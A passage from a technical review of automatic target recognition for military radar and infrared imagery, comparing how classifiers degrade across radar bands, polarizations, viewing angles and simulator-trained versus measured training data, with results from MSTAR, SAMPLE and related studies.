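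Shared scenes can raise the scores, as Shaya's background-only tests on SOC-40 showed. Shaya did not test a change of band or polarization, but a wall's shadow has the same shape in HH and VV, so a network could use it in both. SARATR-X, which came first in both sensor tests, was also better than ConvNeXt at identifying vehicles from the background alone.

A user with a new radar would have no such matching images. The old library would come from other days and places, and several settings would change at once. The ATRNet-STAR tests change only the band or the polarization, with the same drone, bandwidth and image processing. They therefore understate the loss from switching to a different radar, even though the smaller training sets exaggerate the effect of band or polarization alone.

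### Why networks that use phase lost more

When the radar changed from X-band to Ku-band, the two complex-valued networks lost 17 and 27 points of accuracy, and the eight magnitude networks lost 7 to 16. With new polarizations, the complex-valued networks lost 32 and 33 points, and the magnitude networks lost 12 to 26.

Part of the reason is that phase depends on wavelength. An echo from a point at distance R has a phase of 4πR/λ, plus a constant that depends on the reflector. For two points whose distances differ by 20 cm, the phases differ by 12.8 cycles in the X-band and 19.5 in the Ku-band. The image keeps only the fraction of a cycle, so the difference appears as 291° in one band and 173° in the other, although the brightness of the two points may hardly change. A network that learned to recognize a vehicle partly from its phase pattern therefore receives a different pattern when the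 band changes. This phase change does not affect a network that uses only magnitude.

Changing the polarization can also change an echo's phase without changing its brightness. A flat plate returns HH and VV echoes with equal phase, but an ideal metal corner with a horizontal fold returns them with opposite phases. Switching from HH to VV can therefore reverse the phase of one part of a vehicle relative to another.

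Liu and colleagues also blame the sensitivity of phase, but they add that the magnitude images had extra processing to improve their appearance. The magnitude networks also received 8-bit images projected onto the ground, while the complex networks received 32-bit data in line-of-sight coordinates. Seven of the eight magnitude networks started from pre-trained weights.

HDANet is the exception, and it scored about the same as LDSF on SOC-40, so the two make a fairer comparison. With the new band, HDANet lost 10 points and LDSF lost 27, which fits the explanation based on phase. With new polarizations, the gap was much smaller, with HDANet losing 26 points and LDSF losing 33. Lack of pre-training may explain much of the complex networks' polarization loss. Testing this would require training the same network twice on the same recordings, once with phase and once without.

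### Artificial blur, noise and phase errors

Most of the older evidence on image quality comes from MSTAR chips that researchers degraded by computer. In the tests that Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf surveyed, most methods stayed at around 95% accuracy as the resolution coarsened from 0.3 m to 0.7 m, and one convolutional network scored 100%. A T-72's hull covers about 280 resolution cells at 0.3 m and only about 50 at 0.7 m, so classifiers can apparently distinguish ten dissimilar vehicles with little detail. The ground around the vehicles also remains in the images and may help the classifiers.

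Noise tests usually run from a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB, where the signal has ten times the power of the noise, to −10 dB, where it has one tenth. Methods that combined sparse representation with scattering centres did best, though the top methods were almost equal. Liu and colleagues note that A-ConvNet, which is accurate in many other MSTAR tests, is not robust to noise.

A level of −10 dB is less severe than it sounds if the signal is measured as an average over the whole chip. A bright point with 100 times the average power would still be ten times as strong as the noise. How the noise is added also matters. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* adds Gaussian noise to the images. In a real radar, noise enters with the echoes, before the software forms the image, and strengthens or weakens each echo depending on their relative phases.

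Engineers have also simulated phase errors in the transmitted pulse. These errors create weak false copies of each bright point at other distances, and the resulting noise grows with the brightness of the scene. One system that searched for targets, removed false alarms and then matched templates performed about equally well when this noise changed by 3 dB, a factor of two.

In another simulation, the pixel spacing of the test images differed from that of the stored templates, ranging from 0.11 m to 0.25 m compared with the normal 0.20 m. Small mismatches had little effect, but performance fell as the mismatch grew.

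These tests help engineers decide how much blur or timing error a design can tolerate. They don't show how a classifier would perform with another radar, because every degraded image starts as a recording from the original radar. A real radar with a resolution of 0.7 m would probably also have different noise, contrast and viewing angles.

### From a turntable to an aircraft

Recording a library on a turntable would be much cheaper than flying around every vehicle. In 2005, Schimpf and Billner tried to find a T-72 and a BMP-2 in airborne images, with turntable recordings as references (*Robust Target Acquisition using Consecutive Range Doppler Maps*).

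Schimpf and Billner mounted a 35 GHz radar called MEMPHIS on a 47 m tower and recorded vehicles as they turned. They then flew the same radar past 17 objects on a grassy plain, including tanks, missile launchers, decoys and a bus. They matched the depression angle (20°) and the resolution (about 0.75 m by 0.4 m) between the two sets of measurements.

The software calculated up to ten features of each object rather than comparing whole images. These included the object's length, the ratio between its strongest and weakest echoes, and how much its response varied between polarizations. The software then measured how far each object's features were from the turntable averages for the T-72 and the BMP-2. Recognition succeeded if the real T-72 was closer to the T-72 reference than any other object was.

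With one pair of features, each vehicle ranked first in the finished ground map, although another object practically tied with the BMP-2. With another pair, they ranked fifth and sixth. The aircraft also recorded the T-72 in seven successive frames. With the second pair, the T-72 ranked first in one frame when the software judged each frame separately, but in five when it averaged the features over all frames so far.

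Schimpf and Billner call the method viable, which seems right if they mean only that it is feasible. But they used one pass over one example of each vehicle, and ten features allow 45 pairs, so a good result from one pair may be partly luck. They also limited the references to the directions from which the aircraft viewed the vehicles. They changed the platform and surroundings but used the same radar.

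### Other collections and satellites

The two main public collections have no vehicle types in common, so researchers can't use them to test a change of radar directly. They can still test whether features learned from one radar's images are useful for another's.

*General Feature Extraction In SAR Target Classification* (2025) does this with MSTAR and data from SETHI, a French airborne radar. Both sets are X-band, but radars in the same band can still produce quite different images. SETHI's antenna pointed in a fixed direction, while MSTAR's turned to stay aimed at the same spot, and the two sets also differ in brightness scale and image size.

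Liu and colleagues trained networks on SOC-40 and then adapted them to three other radar collections, using five labelled images per class. The prior training helped greatly with vehicles and aircraft, but not noticeably with ships. It makes a new library easier to build, but the user still needs some labelled images from the new radar.

*SED-FOD* (2026) also assumes a few labelled examples. It covers vehicle detection in images from two airborne collections, FARAD and MiniSAR, which differ in clutter and in the echoes from the vehicles.

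Other methods are meant to make the features from two radars similar. In one design that Zhou and colleagues describe, a second network is trained to identify which radar produced an image, and the first network is trained to make the second one fail. This can also remove details that distinguish one vehicle from another. *SED-FOD* lists scattering centres, shadows and fine structure among the details at risk.

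Switching to satellite radar also changes the imaging geometry. Liu and colleagues recorded a few satellite images during their drone flights but left the comparison for a later version of the data. In *Generalization in deep learning-based aircraft classification for SAR imagery* (2024), Pulella, Sica and colleagues used 60 images of five airports from TerraSAR-X and TanDEM-X, twin satellites with the same type of radar. They found that generalization depended more on how the satellite took the image, above all the geometry, than on the type of aircraft.

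The satellite images correspond to depression angles of roughly 38° to 74°. Moving from an aircraft to a satellite can therefore change the viewing angle as well as the instrument, as also happened in a US Air Force trial with a second sensor. A library recorded from the air at 15° would be at least 23° away from any of these satellite images. ConvNeXt lost 33 points over a smaller gap than that, with no change of radar.

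## Do classifiers trained on simulated radar images work on measured ones?

A simulator can compute radar images of a vehicle from a 3D model, without a flight or the vehicle itself. No one can feasibly measure every vehicle from every angle, with every turret position and set of equipment, on every type of ground, and an army may not have a foreign tank to measure. Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026) argue that only simulation can cover so many combinations in *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*. Their classifiers, trained without any measured images, correctly identify 87% of the MSTAR test chips.

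### From a 3D model to a chip

The 3D model describes the vehicle's surface as a mesh of flat facets. The user gives each facet a material, which determines how strongly it reflects, and chooses the radar's direction and settings. Salsa, a simulator from the French engineering company Scalian DS, then works as follows:

1. It sends a dense grid of rays from the radar's direction towards the vehicle and the ground around it.
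2. It follows each ray as it bounces from facet to facet.
3. At the last facet on each path, it calculates the strength and phase of the wave that returns to the radar.
4. It adds these waves in the pixels where a radar would place them. This gives an ideal image with perfectly sharp points and no noise.
5. It blurs the points to the real radar's resolution and adds the radar's thermal noise.

Training software can then add ground clutter of any brightness, so one simulated vehicle can appear on many backgrounds.

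Small errors in the 3D model cause large errors in the phase in step 3. If a plate in the model is 1 cm too far from the radar, the round-trip path is 2 cm too long, and at a wavelength of 3.1 cm the phase is wrong by about 230°. Two echoes that cancel in the measured image may then add up in the simulated one. A simulation can therefore put most bright points in roughly the right places, but it can't reliably predict how bright each one will be.

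A real radar combines hundreds or thousands of pulses from along its flight path, but Salsa's fast mode calculates only the view from the middle of the path. If something hides a wheel for half of the real path, the wheel is either fully visible or missing in the simulated image.

MOCEM, an older simulator from the same company, takes the same shortcut. It searches the mesh for shapes that dominate radar images, such as plates and corners, and calculates the echo of each with a formula instead of tracing rays. MOCEM took two weeks on two ordinary PCs to produce 21,600 images of the ten MSTAR types. Salsa produced the same number in about seven minutes on one graphics card, with rays 1 cm apart.

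Accuracy on MSTAR peaked at 85% with rays 1 cm apart and was about the same with rays 1 mm apart. It was still 79.5% at a spacing of 10 cm, which is more than three wavelengths, but fell to 41.6% at about 32 cm.

### Where simulated images differ from measured ones

The radar is the easiest part to simulate because its users know its resolution and noise level, but the vehicle is harder. Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux (2022), in *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models*, downloaded 3D models from the internet and compared them with photographs of the MSTAR vehicles. The model of the D7 bulldozer was 25 cm too wide and 30 cm too long, and its blade was in the wrong position. The model of the ZIL-131 truck was 40 cm too long and lacked the front winch and rear bumper. The turret on the ZSU-23-4 model pointed the wrong way, and a log tied to the back had the properties of metal in the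 simulation.

Real vehicles also have dents, dirt and manufacturing variations, which *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset* lists among the differences that remain even with carefully prepared models. It describes the usual simulated ground as flat apart from random roughness, with no plants or rocks. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) calls such backgrounds "more benign" than measured ones. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Segmented Randomization*, found that the simulated ground had weaker grain than the ground in measured images and a different average brightness.

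The ground also affects the image of the vehicle, because some radar echoes bounce off both, and their strength depends on how rough the soil is. A simulator that models the vehicle and the ground separately leaves these echoes out.

### SAMPLE and its matched pairs

The US Air Force Research Laboratory released SAMPLE, a set of paired measured and simulated chips, in 2019. The public part has 1,345 pairs covering ten vehicle types. Five are also in the usual MSTAR test, and the other five are American vehicles such as the M1 tank. In the standard experiment, a network trains on 806 simulated chips at depression angles of 14° to 16° and classifies 539 measured chips at 17°.

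To isolate the errors of simulation, the laboratory removed as many other differences as it could. Its staff started with detailed models from the MSTAR programme, used photographs and reports to put doors, hatches and equipment in the positions they had during the flights, and copied the radar's settings. Even so, networks trained on the simulated images lost a lot of accuracy on measured ones, while networks trained on measured images were almost perfect.

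This design suits research but overstates accuracy in the field. A user won't have photographs showing which hatches are open on an enemy tank. The azimuths run only from 10° to 80°, which leaves out views from straight ahead, the side and behind. Camus and colleagues say these may be the hardest. The laboratory also shifted each measured chip to line up its vehicle with the one in the simulated chip. Doing this in the field would require knowing the vehicle's type before classifying it.

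### Results with and without measured images

In the table below, the figures for Cha, Ødegaard, Delhommé and the generative networks come from the 2026 paper by Camus and colleagues. Inkawhich, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging a Gap in SAR-ATR*, trained classifiers only on simulated SAMPLE images, as Kim and colleagues did later. Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025), in *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, trained on images from two simulators, MOCEM and Salsa.

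| Study | Measured images in training | Measured test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cha et al., 2018 | Yes, to refine simulated images | Not stated | 55% |
| Generative networks, 2018 and 2020 | Yes, to refine simulated images | Not stated | Almost 95% |
| Ødegaard et al., 2016 | None | Ships, judging by the title | 65% |
| Inkawhich and colleagues, 2021 | None | SAMPLE | Almost 95% |
| Kim and colleagues, 2024 | None | SAMPLE | 94.7% |
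| Delhommé et al., 2025 | None | MSTAR | Almost 71% |
| Camus and colleagues, 2022 | None | MSTAR | 75.3% |
| Camus and colleagues, 2025 | None | MSTAR | 87.9% |
| Camus and colleagues, 2026 | None | MSTAR | 87% |

Classifiers trained without measured images of vehicles reached about 95% accuracy on SAMPLE and 71% to 88% on MSTAR. MSTAR covers the full circle of azimuths, and the 3D models used to simulate its vehicles don't match them.

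### Refining simulated images with measured ones

Two teams used generative adversarial networks to make simulated images look like measured ones. One network alters the simulated images, and training adjusts it until a second network can no longer tell them from measured images. Classifiers trained on the altered images scored almost 95% in these studies.

The method needs measured images, but simulation is most needed for vehicle types that have none. Camus and colleagues found in 2020 that networks that alter simulated images can't refine images of types missing from their training data. This is probably because the network learns corrections for particular vehicles, such as the true brightness of a T-72's fuel drums, and has no example of the right correction for a new vehicle.

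The 95% may also depend partly on the background. If the measured images come from MSTAR, the network that alters the simulated chips could also copy in the differences in ground between classes, and the classifier could then use the ground to tell the classes apart.

Another approach, which Malmgren-Hansen and colleagues used in 2017, trains a network first on simulated images and then on a small number of measured ones. In *Graph pretraining approach to utilize synthetic data for SAR ATR*, Parks, Gauch and colleagues (2024) found that two natural versions of this idea failed and proposed a different form of pre-training, which still requires measured images of vehicles.

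Measured images of empty ground are much easier to get than measured images of vehicles. *Training Deep Learning Models with Hybrid Datasets for Robust Automatic Target Detection* (2024) describes detectors trained on simulated vehicles inserted at random places in measured scenes. The network therefore trains on realistic clutter without needing any measured vehicles, but an inserted vehicle's echoes don't change to match the ground where it is placed.

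### How classifiers reached 95% on SAMPLE

In tests by Inkawhich and colleagues, ResNet18, an ordinary network trained on simulated images, classified 63.8% of measured images correctly. Accuracy rose to 91.1% when they added random noise to the training images, switched off some of the network's units at random during training, and trained it to be less than fully certain of its answers. Averaging the outputs of several networks brought accuracy close to 95%.

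Kim and colleagues varied the ground instead. Their software fits three bell curves to the brightness values of each simulated chip. The two darker curves describe mostly clutter and shadow, and the brightest mostly the vehicle. The software adds noise to the whole chip, changes the average brightness of the darker curves by up to 60% and their spread by up to 40%, and adjusts the pixels to fit. It leaves the brightest curve unchanged, which preserves the strongest points on the vehicle. ResNet18's accuracy rose from 52.5% to 94.7%, and all eight networks in the study reached at least 87.5%.

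Separating the vehicle from the ground with an exact outline worked less well. When Kim and colleagues did this and then varied the brightness, ResNet18 scored only 75% to 78%, which they attribute to artificial edges along the outline. The software that uses bell curves also alters the vehicle's fainter parts, which a network may otherwise learn too precisely.

The brightness scale also matters. Kreucher, in *SAR-ATR Using EO-based Deep Networks*, trained more than thirty designs on simulated SAMPLE chips, repeating each training run 100 times. The best preparation was usually to keep only the 400 brightest of a chip's 16,384 pixels and reduce them to six brightness levels. This removes most of the ground, along with the fine brightness differences that a simulator can't predict. Scarnati and Lewis (2019), in *A deep learning approach to the Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled*, also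 found that reducing the grain and the number of brightness levels, combined with transferring clutter between images, helped when they had no measured training images.

Differences in preparation may also explain why the same ResNet18 scored 63.8% in one study and 52.5% in the other before any improvements. This gap makes it hard to compare methods across papers.

The settings may also be tuned slightly too closely to the test. Kim and colleagues chose the noise level after trying five values and chose the brightness changes from accuracy curves, apparently measured on the same 539 chips. A user with no measured images couldn't tune a classifier this way.

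### What happens when the match is less exact

In 2022, Camus and colleagues changed SAMPLE by removing the shifts that line up the measured chips with the simulated ones and by adding the other MSTAR versions of the T-72 and BMP-2. Single networks had scored about 90% on the original test, but on this version they scored 49% with the best of Inkawhich and colleagues' methods. Training them with random shifts of up to five pixels, or about 1 m, raised the best score to 66%.

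The paper doesn't separate the effects of the two changes, but a rough calculation shows that the added vehicles alone can't explain the fall to 49%. They supply about a quarter of the new test images, so a network that got all of them wrong and still identified 90% of the others would score about 67% overall. Losing the alignment must therefore have greatly reduced accuracy on vehicles whose 3D models still matched. Much of this loss is avoidable, since random shifts are easy to add during training.

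In a second test, Kim and colleagues used software to place the measured vehicles on other ground from MSTAR, and ResNet18 scored 93.5%. But the vehicles kept their original shadows and stayed lined up with the simulated ones, and this time every test chip had a simulated partner at the same angle in the training set. Without any random variation, ResNet18 scored 79.7% on the new ground, compared with 52.5% in the original test, probably because the exact match of angles and the larger training set helped more than the new ground hurt.

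### Random variation and adversarial training

Camus and colleagues trained their own classifier on images of the ten MSTAR types, simulated from the downloaded models at depression angles of 16°, 17° and 18°. They tested it on the 3,203 MSTAR chips at 15°, one degree below the lowest simulated angle.

Their main tool is domain randomization, which varies the simulated conditions so widely that the real ones should fall somewhere inside the range. Each time a chip came up in training, the software chose new values at random:

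- The resolution ranged from about 0.2 m to 0.35 m.
- The ground's brightness varied by a factor of about 30, and its grain varied too.
- The thermal noise varied by a factor of ten.
- The vehicle moved by up to five pixels in each direction.
- Half of the vehicle's brightest points disappeared.

They combined this with adversarial training, which alters each training image in the way that most increases the network's error. The training program calculates g, the rate at which the error rises as each pixel gets brighter, and adds

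2g / |g|

to the image, where |g| is the overall size of g. The change is small, but the network has to learn features that survive it. Finally, Camus and colleagues averaged the outputs of ten networks and applied each network to 20 slightly shifted copies of every test chip.

They measured what each part contributed:

| Training and testing method | Accuracy on MSTAR |
|---|---|
| ResNet18 alone | 23.5% |
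| With random shifts | 43.1% |
| With the other random variations | 50.5% |
| With adversarial training | 66.7% |
| With a larger network, DenseNet121 | 73.4% |
| With ten networks averaged | 74.2% |
| With 20 shifted copies of each test chip | 75.3% |

The two lowest scores come from the best of the fixed ground brightness levels that Camus and colleagues tried, which was close to the real level in MSTAR. With the worst level, the scores were 19.3% and 25.5%. The other random variations therefore add seven points if the user guesses the brightness well and 25 points if the user guesses badly.

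Adding noise and switching off units together raised ResNet18's accuracy from 63.8% to 88.3% on SAMPLE, but lowered it from 43.1% to 30.0% on the MOCEM images with random shifts. A high score on SAMPLE therefore doesn't reliably show which method will work with less exact 3D models.

Accuracy ranged from 95.9% for the 2S1 howitzer to 47.6% for the BRDM-2 scout car. The known faults in the 3D models don't explain the pattern well. The D7 bulldozer's model had the wrong size and blade position, but accuracy for the D7 was still 81.8%, while Camus and colleagues list no fault in the BRDM-2 model. A user who checks the 3D models against photographs probably couldn't tell which types the classifier will confuse.

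Accuracy also rose with the number of simulated images. A ResNet18 trained with random variation and adversarial training scored 64.1% with 386 images and 78.8% with 2,215, when tested on the five vehicle types that MSTAR and SAMPLE share, at azimuths of 10° to 80°. The best method trained on SAMPLE's simulated images scored 55.5% on the same test, even though SAMPLE's 3D models matched the exact vehicle in 60% of the test images. Matching the vehicle exactly may matter less than training on many varied images, although the training methods also differed.

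### Two simulators compared

In 2025, Camus and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier on images simulated with MOCEM and Salsa from the same 3D models and materials. Training on the MOCEM images gave 80.6% accuracy, about five points more than in 2022. They credit the gain to a finer grid that places bright points more precisely within a pixel. Training on the Salsa images gave 86.4%, and training on both sets gave 87.9%.

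The gap of almost six points between simulators is probably real, which means that a score on simulated data depends on both the simulator and the classifier. The extra 1.6 points from combining them are less certain. In 2022, accuracy varied by about as much, from 74.4% to 76.2%, depending on which ten networks the group averaged, and the 2025 paper gives only one figure for each case. The combination also had more training images than either simulator alone.

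Most of the remaining errors are understandable. The classifier labeled 20.4% of the T-72 images as the T-62, a tank of about the same size. Counting both answers as "tank" would raise accuracy to 92.1%. That may be enough for some purposes, but it makes the task easier than the ten-class test that produced the 99% figure for training on measured images.

### The ground under the vehicle

In a 2026 study, Camus and colleagues examined echoes that bounce between the vehicle and the ground. They simulated the same vehicles on different surfaces, trained three networks for each surface and tested them on MSTAR.

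| Simulated ground | Height variation | Accuracy on MSTAR |
|---|---|---|
| No echoes between vehicle and ground | – | 77.9% |
| Perfectly flat | 0 | 79.4% |
| Smooth, like tarmac | 0.4 cm | 84.5% |
| Short grass | 0.8 cm | 85.5% |
| Moderately rough bare soil | 1.2 cm | 86.4% |
| Gently undulating | 1 cm | 82.3% |
| Extremely rough | 8 cm | 85.9% |

Leaving out the echoes between vehicle and ground lowered accuracy by 8.5 points, and assuming flat ground lowered it by 7. Even among the rough surfaces, the worst choice lowered it by 4. Spacing the rays 10 cm apart instead of 1 cm lowered it by about 5.5 points, so modeling the ground badly reduced accuracy more than sampling the vehicle very coarsely.

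Physics explains why roughness is so important. Flat ground acts like a mirror and forms a corner with the side of the hull, which produces a strong, narrow echo. On rough ground, by a standard approximation, the share of the mirror-like reflection that remains is

exp[−(4πσ sin δ / λ)²],

where σ is the standard deviation of the ground's height, δ is the depression angle and λ is the wavelength. In the X-band at 15°, this share is 84% for a σ of 0.4 cm, about a fifth for 1.2 cm and practically zero for 3 cm. The rest of the energy scatters in other directions, and some of it still reaches the radar. The sharp line beside the hull becomes a weaker, more irregular patch.

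Moisture has a smaller effect. At the same angle and with HH polarization, smooth dry soil reflects about 48% of the power and very wet soil about 76%. This is consistent with Camus and colleagues' finding of only minor differences in accuracy between dry and wet ground.

The simulated surfaces may not closely match the real ones they are named after. MSTAR's vehicles stood on grass, but networks trained with simulated bare soil scored one point higher than those trained with simulated grass. That difference could easily be chance, since each score is an average of only three networks.

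A user won't usually know how rough the ground under an enemy vehicle is. Camus and colleagues therefore simulated each of their 21,600 views with 30 ground variants, producing 648,000 images in less than four hours. During training, the software picked a ground at random each time it used a view. The resulting networks averaged 86.5% accuracy, practically the same as with the best single surface, but without the need to guess the right ground. Averaging the outputs of five of them gave 87%.

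Researchers can't use MSTAR to test whether a classifier trained on simulated images works on different ground, because all its vehicles stood on similar grass. Camus and colleagues tested this on simulated images instead. Networks trained on one surface scored 93.0% on new images with the same kind of surface and about 89% on other kinds. Networks trained on all the surfaces averaged 93.6%. These results support varying the ground in training. However, the test used the same simulator and 3D models as the training, with small harmful changes to the images standing in for the difference between simulation and reality, so the absolute scores are weak evidence of accuracy on measured images.

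### How far behind measured training is it?

A classifier with 87% accuracy misclassifies about 416 of the 3,203 MSTAR chips, while one trained on measured images misclassifies about 32.

Training on measured images has an unfair advantage in this test because the same vehicles and ground appear in the training and test images. The ground probably explains only a little of the gap, since Shaya's network lost less than a point of accuracy without the surroundings. The simulated training images have random ground, so a network trained on them can't learn to associate a background with a vehicle type. That network's 87% accuracy should therefore come almost entirely from the vehicle, its shadow and the echoes between vehicle and ground.

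Using the same individual vehicles may matter more. In 2022, Camus and colleagues trained a network on measured chips of all ten types but kept only one version of the T-72 and one of the BMP-2. They averaged the results of 100 training runs for each choice of version.

| Type | Measured training, same vehicle | Measured training, other versions | Simulated training, all versions |
|---|---|---|---|
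| T-72 | 93.4% | 71.6% | 77.2% |
| BMP-2 | 80.5% | 67.7% | 80.2% |

For these two types, classifiers trained on simulated images scored 6 and 12 points higher than classifiers trained on measured images of a different version of the vehicle. This result is the best evidence that the 99% benchmark overstates the accuracy measured images would give in practice. It also comes from a more demanding test of variants than the four-class test by Wang and colleagues.

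The comparison is still biased in favour of simulation. For the measured images, Camus and colleagues used a 2015 network design, without the random variation, adversarial training or averaging they used with the simulated images. That network was weak even on the vehicle it had trained on, recognizing only 80.5% of the BMP-2 chips. Wang and colleagues' newer network scored 99.2% on unfamiliar T-72s, although in an easier test. A fair comparison would use the same methods to train two copies of a modern network, one on measured chips of a single vehicle and the other on simulated chips, and then test both on other vehicles of that type. Camus and colleagues also call for more experiments on this point.

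### What a test on one site can prove

The MSTAR results show that downloaded 3D models are good enough to separate ten vehicle types most of the time on open grass, with a known radar and a depression angle within a degree of the simulated ones. This is a considerable achievement, given that the models had turrets pointing the wrong way and whole parts missing. But none of the test vehicles stood beside a wall or under a tree, and the 87% accuracy was measured under standard conditions in every respect except the vehicle itself.

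The group also developed its method on the same test chips from 2022 to 2026. In 2026, for example, it chose the ray spacing by comparing accuracy on MSTAR. Each such choice can raise the score slightly without making the classifier better on other data. All three papers come from the company that built the simulators, and the French defence ministry funded at least the last two, so independent replication would be particularly useful.

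The 2025 paper mentions one test outside MSTAR, on measured images of different vehicles taken with a different radar and from different viewing angles. The team that trained the classifiers had never seen the test data. The paper reports "similar results" but doesn't give the accuracy, the number of vehicle types or a description of the ground. With those details, this test would be stronger evidence than any of the MSTAR scores.

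Every test chip in these studies shows one of the ten simulated vehicle types, so the studies also don't test how classifiers handle vehicles outside the library. *SAMPLE with a side of MSTAR*, by Lewis, Ashby and Zelnio, adds the rest of the public MSTAR images to SAMPLE and defines experiments that include unfamiliar vehicles. Simulation could help here too, because a civilian truck takes no more effort to simulate than a tank.

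Camus and colleagues plan to turn turrets, add and remove fuel tanks, and put trees and bushes around the vehicles in future simulations. They also suggest that measured images of a target are more useful for adjusting the simulation and checking the classifier than for training. That seems sensible when there are only a few dozen measured images of a new tank, since training on them would leave none for testing the classifier.

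## Do classifiers of visible and infrared images degrade in the same way?

Like radar classifiers, visible and infrared classifiers lose accuracy when the viewing angle or location changes, and when their training images come from a simulator. Distance, light and heat also affect them much more than they affect radar. The published results are harder to compare than those for radar because most measure how well software both finds and classifies objects.

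### What changes a camera's image

A radar can keep the same resolution in metres at a greater distance by flying a longer path. A camera has a fixed number of pixels for its field of view, so each pixel covers more of the scene as the distance grows. The infrared camera behind the main military data set spreads 640 pixels over 3.4°, according to *Detection and Confirmation of Multiple Human Targets Using Pixel-Wise Code Aperture Measurements*. For a T-72 about 7 m long and 2.2 m high, seen from the side, this gives:

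| Distance | Width of one pixel | Size of the tank in the image |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 km | 9 cm | 76 × 24 pixels |
| 1.5 km | 14 cm | 50 × 16 pixels |
| 2.0 km | 19 cm | 38 × 12 pixels |
| 2.5 km | 23 cm | 30 × 9 pixels |
| 3.0 km | 28 cm | 25 × 8 pixels |
| 5.0 km | 46 cm | 15 × 5 pixels |

When an overhead camera is tilted by an angle θ from the vertical, a roof at height h appears displaced from its base by h · tan(θ), away from the camera. At 50° this is about 3 m for a vehicle 2.5 m high and 12 m for a building 10 m high. In a visible image, shadows point away from the sun rather than the sensor, so they move during the day even if the camera doesn't. Snow and leaves change how the ground looks, and haze, dust or a camouflage net can hide detail.

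Infrared images also depend on temperature. At a wavelength λ, the radiation from a surface at an absolute temperature T grows roughly as

exp(−14,388 / (λT)),

with λ in micrometres and T in kelvins. In the middle of the mid-wave infrared band (3 to 5 µm), a plate at 37 °C gives off about 1.5 times as much as one at 27 °C, and an exhaust pipe at 127 °C about 20 times as much. A running vehicle therefore has a few very bright spots, which disappear after the engine cools. d’Acremont, Fablet and colleagues (2019), in *CNN-Based Target Recognition and Identification for Infrared Imaging in Defense Systems*, warn that cold, stationary vehicles blend into the background and that engine smoke can mask part of a running one.

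*Deep Learning-Based Target Tracking and Classification for Low Quality Videos* (Kwan, Chou and colleagues, 2019) describes mid-wave infrared cameras as tolerant of smoke, dust and fog. This is reasonable for fine smoke, but fog droplets are often larger than the wavelengths these cameras detect, so thick fog can block both visible and mid-wave infrared cameras.

### Detection scores and average precision

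A detector receives a whole image, not a chip, and returns boxes, each with a name and a confidence. It can get the name wrong, but it can also miss a vehicle, report one that isn't there or place the box badly.

Researchers usually score detectors by average precision. For each vehicle type, they rank all the boxes labeled as that type by confidence and work down the list. At each step, precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of real vehicles of that type already found. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall.

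Suppose a test set contains four tanks and the detector draws four "tank" boxes. Ranked from most to least confident, the boxes are right, right, wrong and right. Precision is 1, 1 and 3/4 at the three correct boxes, and the missed tank counts as zero. Average precision is then (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4, or 69%. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of the average precisions for all vehicle types.

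A predicted box counts as correct if it has the right class and overlaps the labelled box enough. The overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. mAP50 requires an overlap of at least 50%, while plain mAP usually averages the results over thresholds from 50% to 95%.

These thresholds are harder to meet for small targets. If a detector places the T-72's box two pixels too far right and two too low, the overlap is 81% at 1 km but 53% at 3 km. A low mAP at long range can therefore come from missed vehicles and misplaced boxes as well as wrong class labels, so subtracting it from a classification accuracy doesn't measure the loss in classification accuracy.

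### View angle and place in satellite images

The best-controlled test of angle concerns buildings. Weir, Lindenbaum and colleagues (2019), in *SpaceNet MVOI*, used 27 satellite images of the same 665 km² around Atlanta, taken within five minutes at angles of 7.8° to 54° from the vertical. The season and weather were therefore the same in every image. They trained networks to outline buildings in part of the area and tested them on the rest. An outline counted as correct if it overlapped the true one by more than 50%. The score is

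F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is precision and R is recall. The results for TernausNet, the best network, were:

| Tested at | Trained at all angles | Trained up to 25° | Trained at 25° to 40° | Trained at 40° and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 25° | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| 25° to 40° | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| 40° and above | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.27 |

A network trained on nearly vertical views fell from 0.59 to 0.04 on the most slanted ones. A network trained on slanted views reached only 0.27 on them, so about 0.32 of the 0.55 loss is due to slanted views being harder, and 0.23 to the first network never having seen them. In Shaya's radar tests, by contrast, every depression angle was almost equally easy for a network trained at it, so nearly all of the loss at a new angle came from the network not having trained there.

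Part of this contrast comes from the scoring. Weir and colleagues drew the true outlines around the base of each building, so a network has to correct for the apparent lean of the roof for its outline to be counted as correct, a step that classifying vehicles doesn't require.

Slanted images are also coarser, with pixels of up to 1.67 m instead of 0.46 m. To check whether this caused the drop, the group reduced the resolution of every image to 1.67 m per pixel and retrained the network. The scores barely changed, at 0.59, 0.41 and 0.22. This result doesn't apply to vehicles, because a car 4.5 m long spans about ten of the finer pixels but fewer than three of the coarser ones. Weir and colleagues mention other work in which detectors found small cars more easily in sharpened images.

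Networks did worse on views facing south than on views facing north. The satellite recorded the images on 22 December, when the sun never rises above 33° in Atlanta and a building 10 m high casts a shadow at least 15 m long. Views facing north show the sunlit walls, while views facing south show the shaded ones. A radar sensor provides its own illumination, so changing the viewing direction doesn't swap lit sides for dark ones in this way.

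A change of place was even more damaging. The group found that its Atlanta network barely generalized to other cities. *WILDS* (2020) includes a broader test of place and time, in which networks sort satellite images into 62 types of building or land use. The test images are from later years than the training images, and the score is the accuracy in the worst of five world regions. According to *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), that region is usually Africa, which has fewer training images than every region except Oceania. A shortage of images may contribute, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Oceania has even fewer and usually scores higher.

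Neither test involves vehicle types. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) comes closer, using new military images taken from the air and the ground, including small and partly hidden objects. But it merges tanks, trucks, cars and buses into a single "vehicle" class so that it can use models trained on civilian drone images. It can therefore test whether such models find military vehicles, but not whether they can tell a tank from a truck.

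### Infrared vehicles at a new distance

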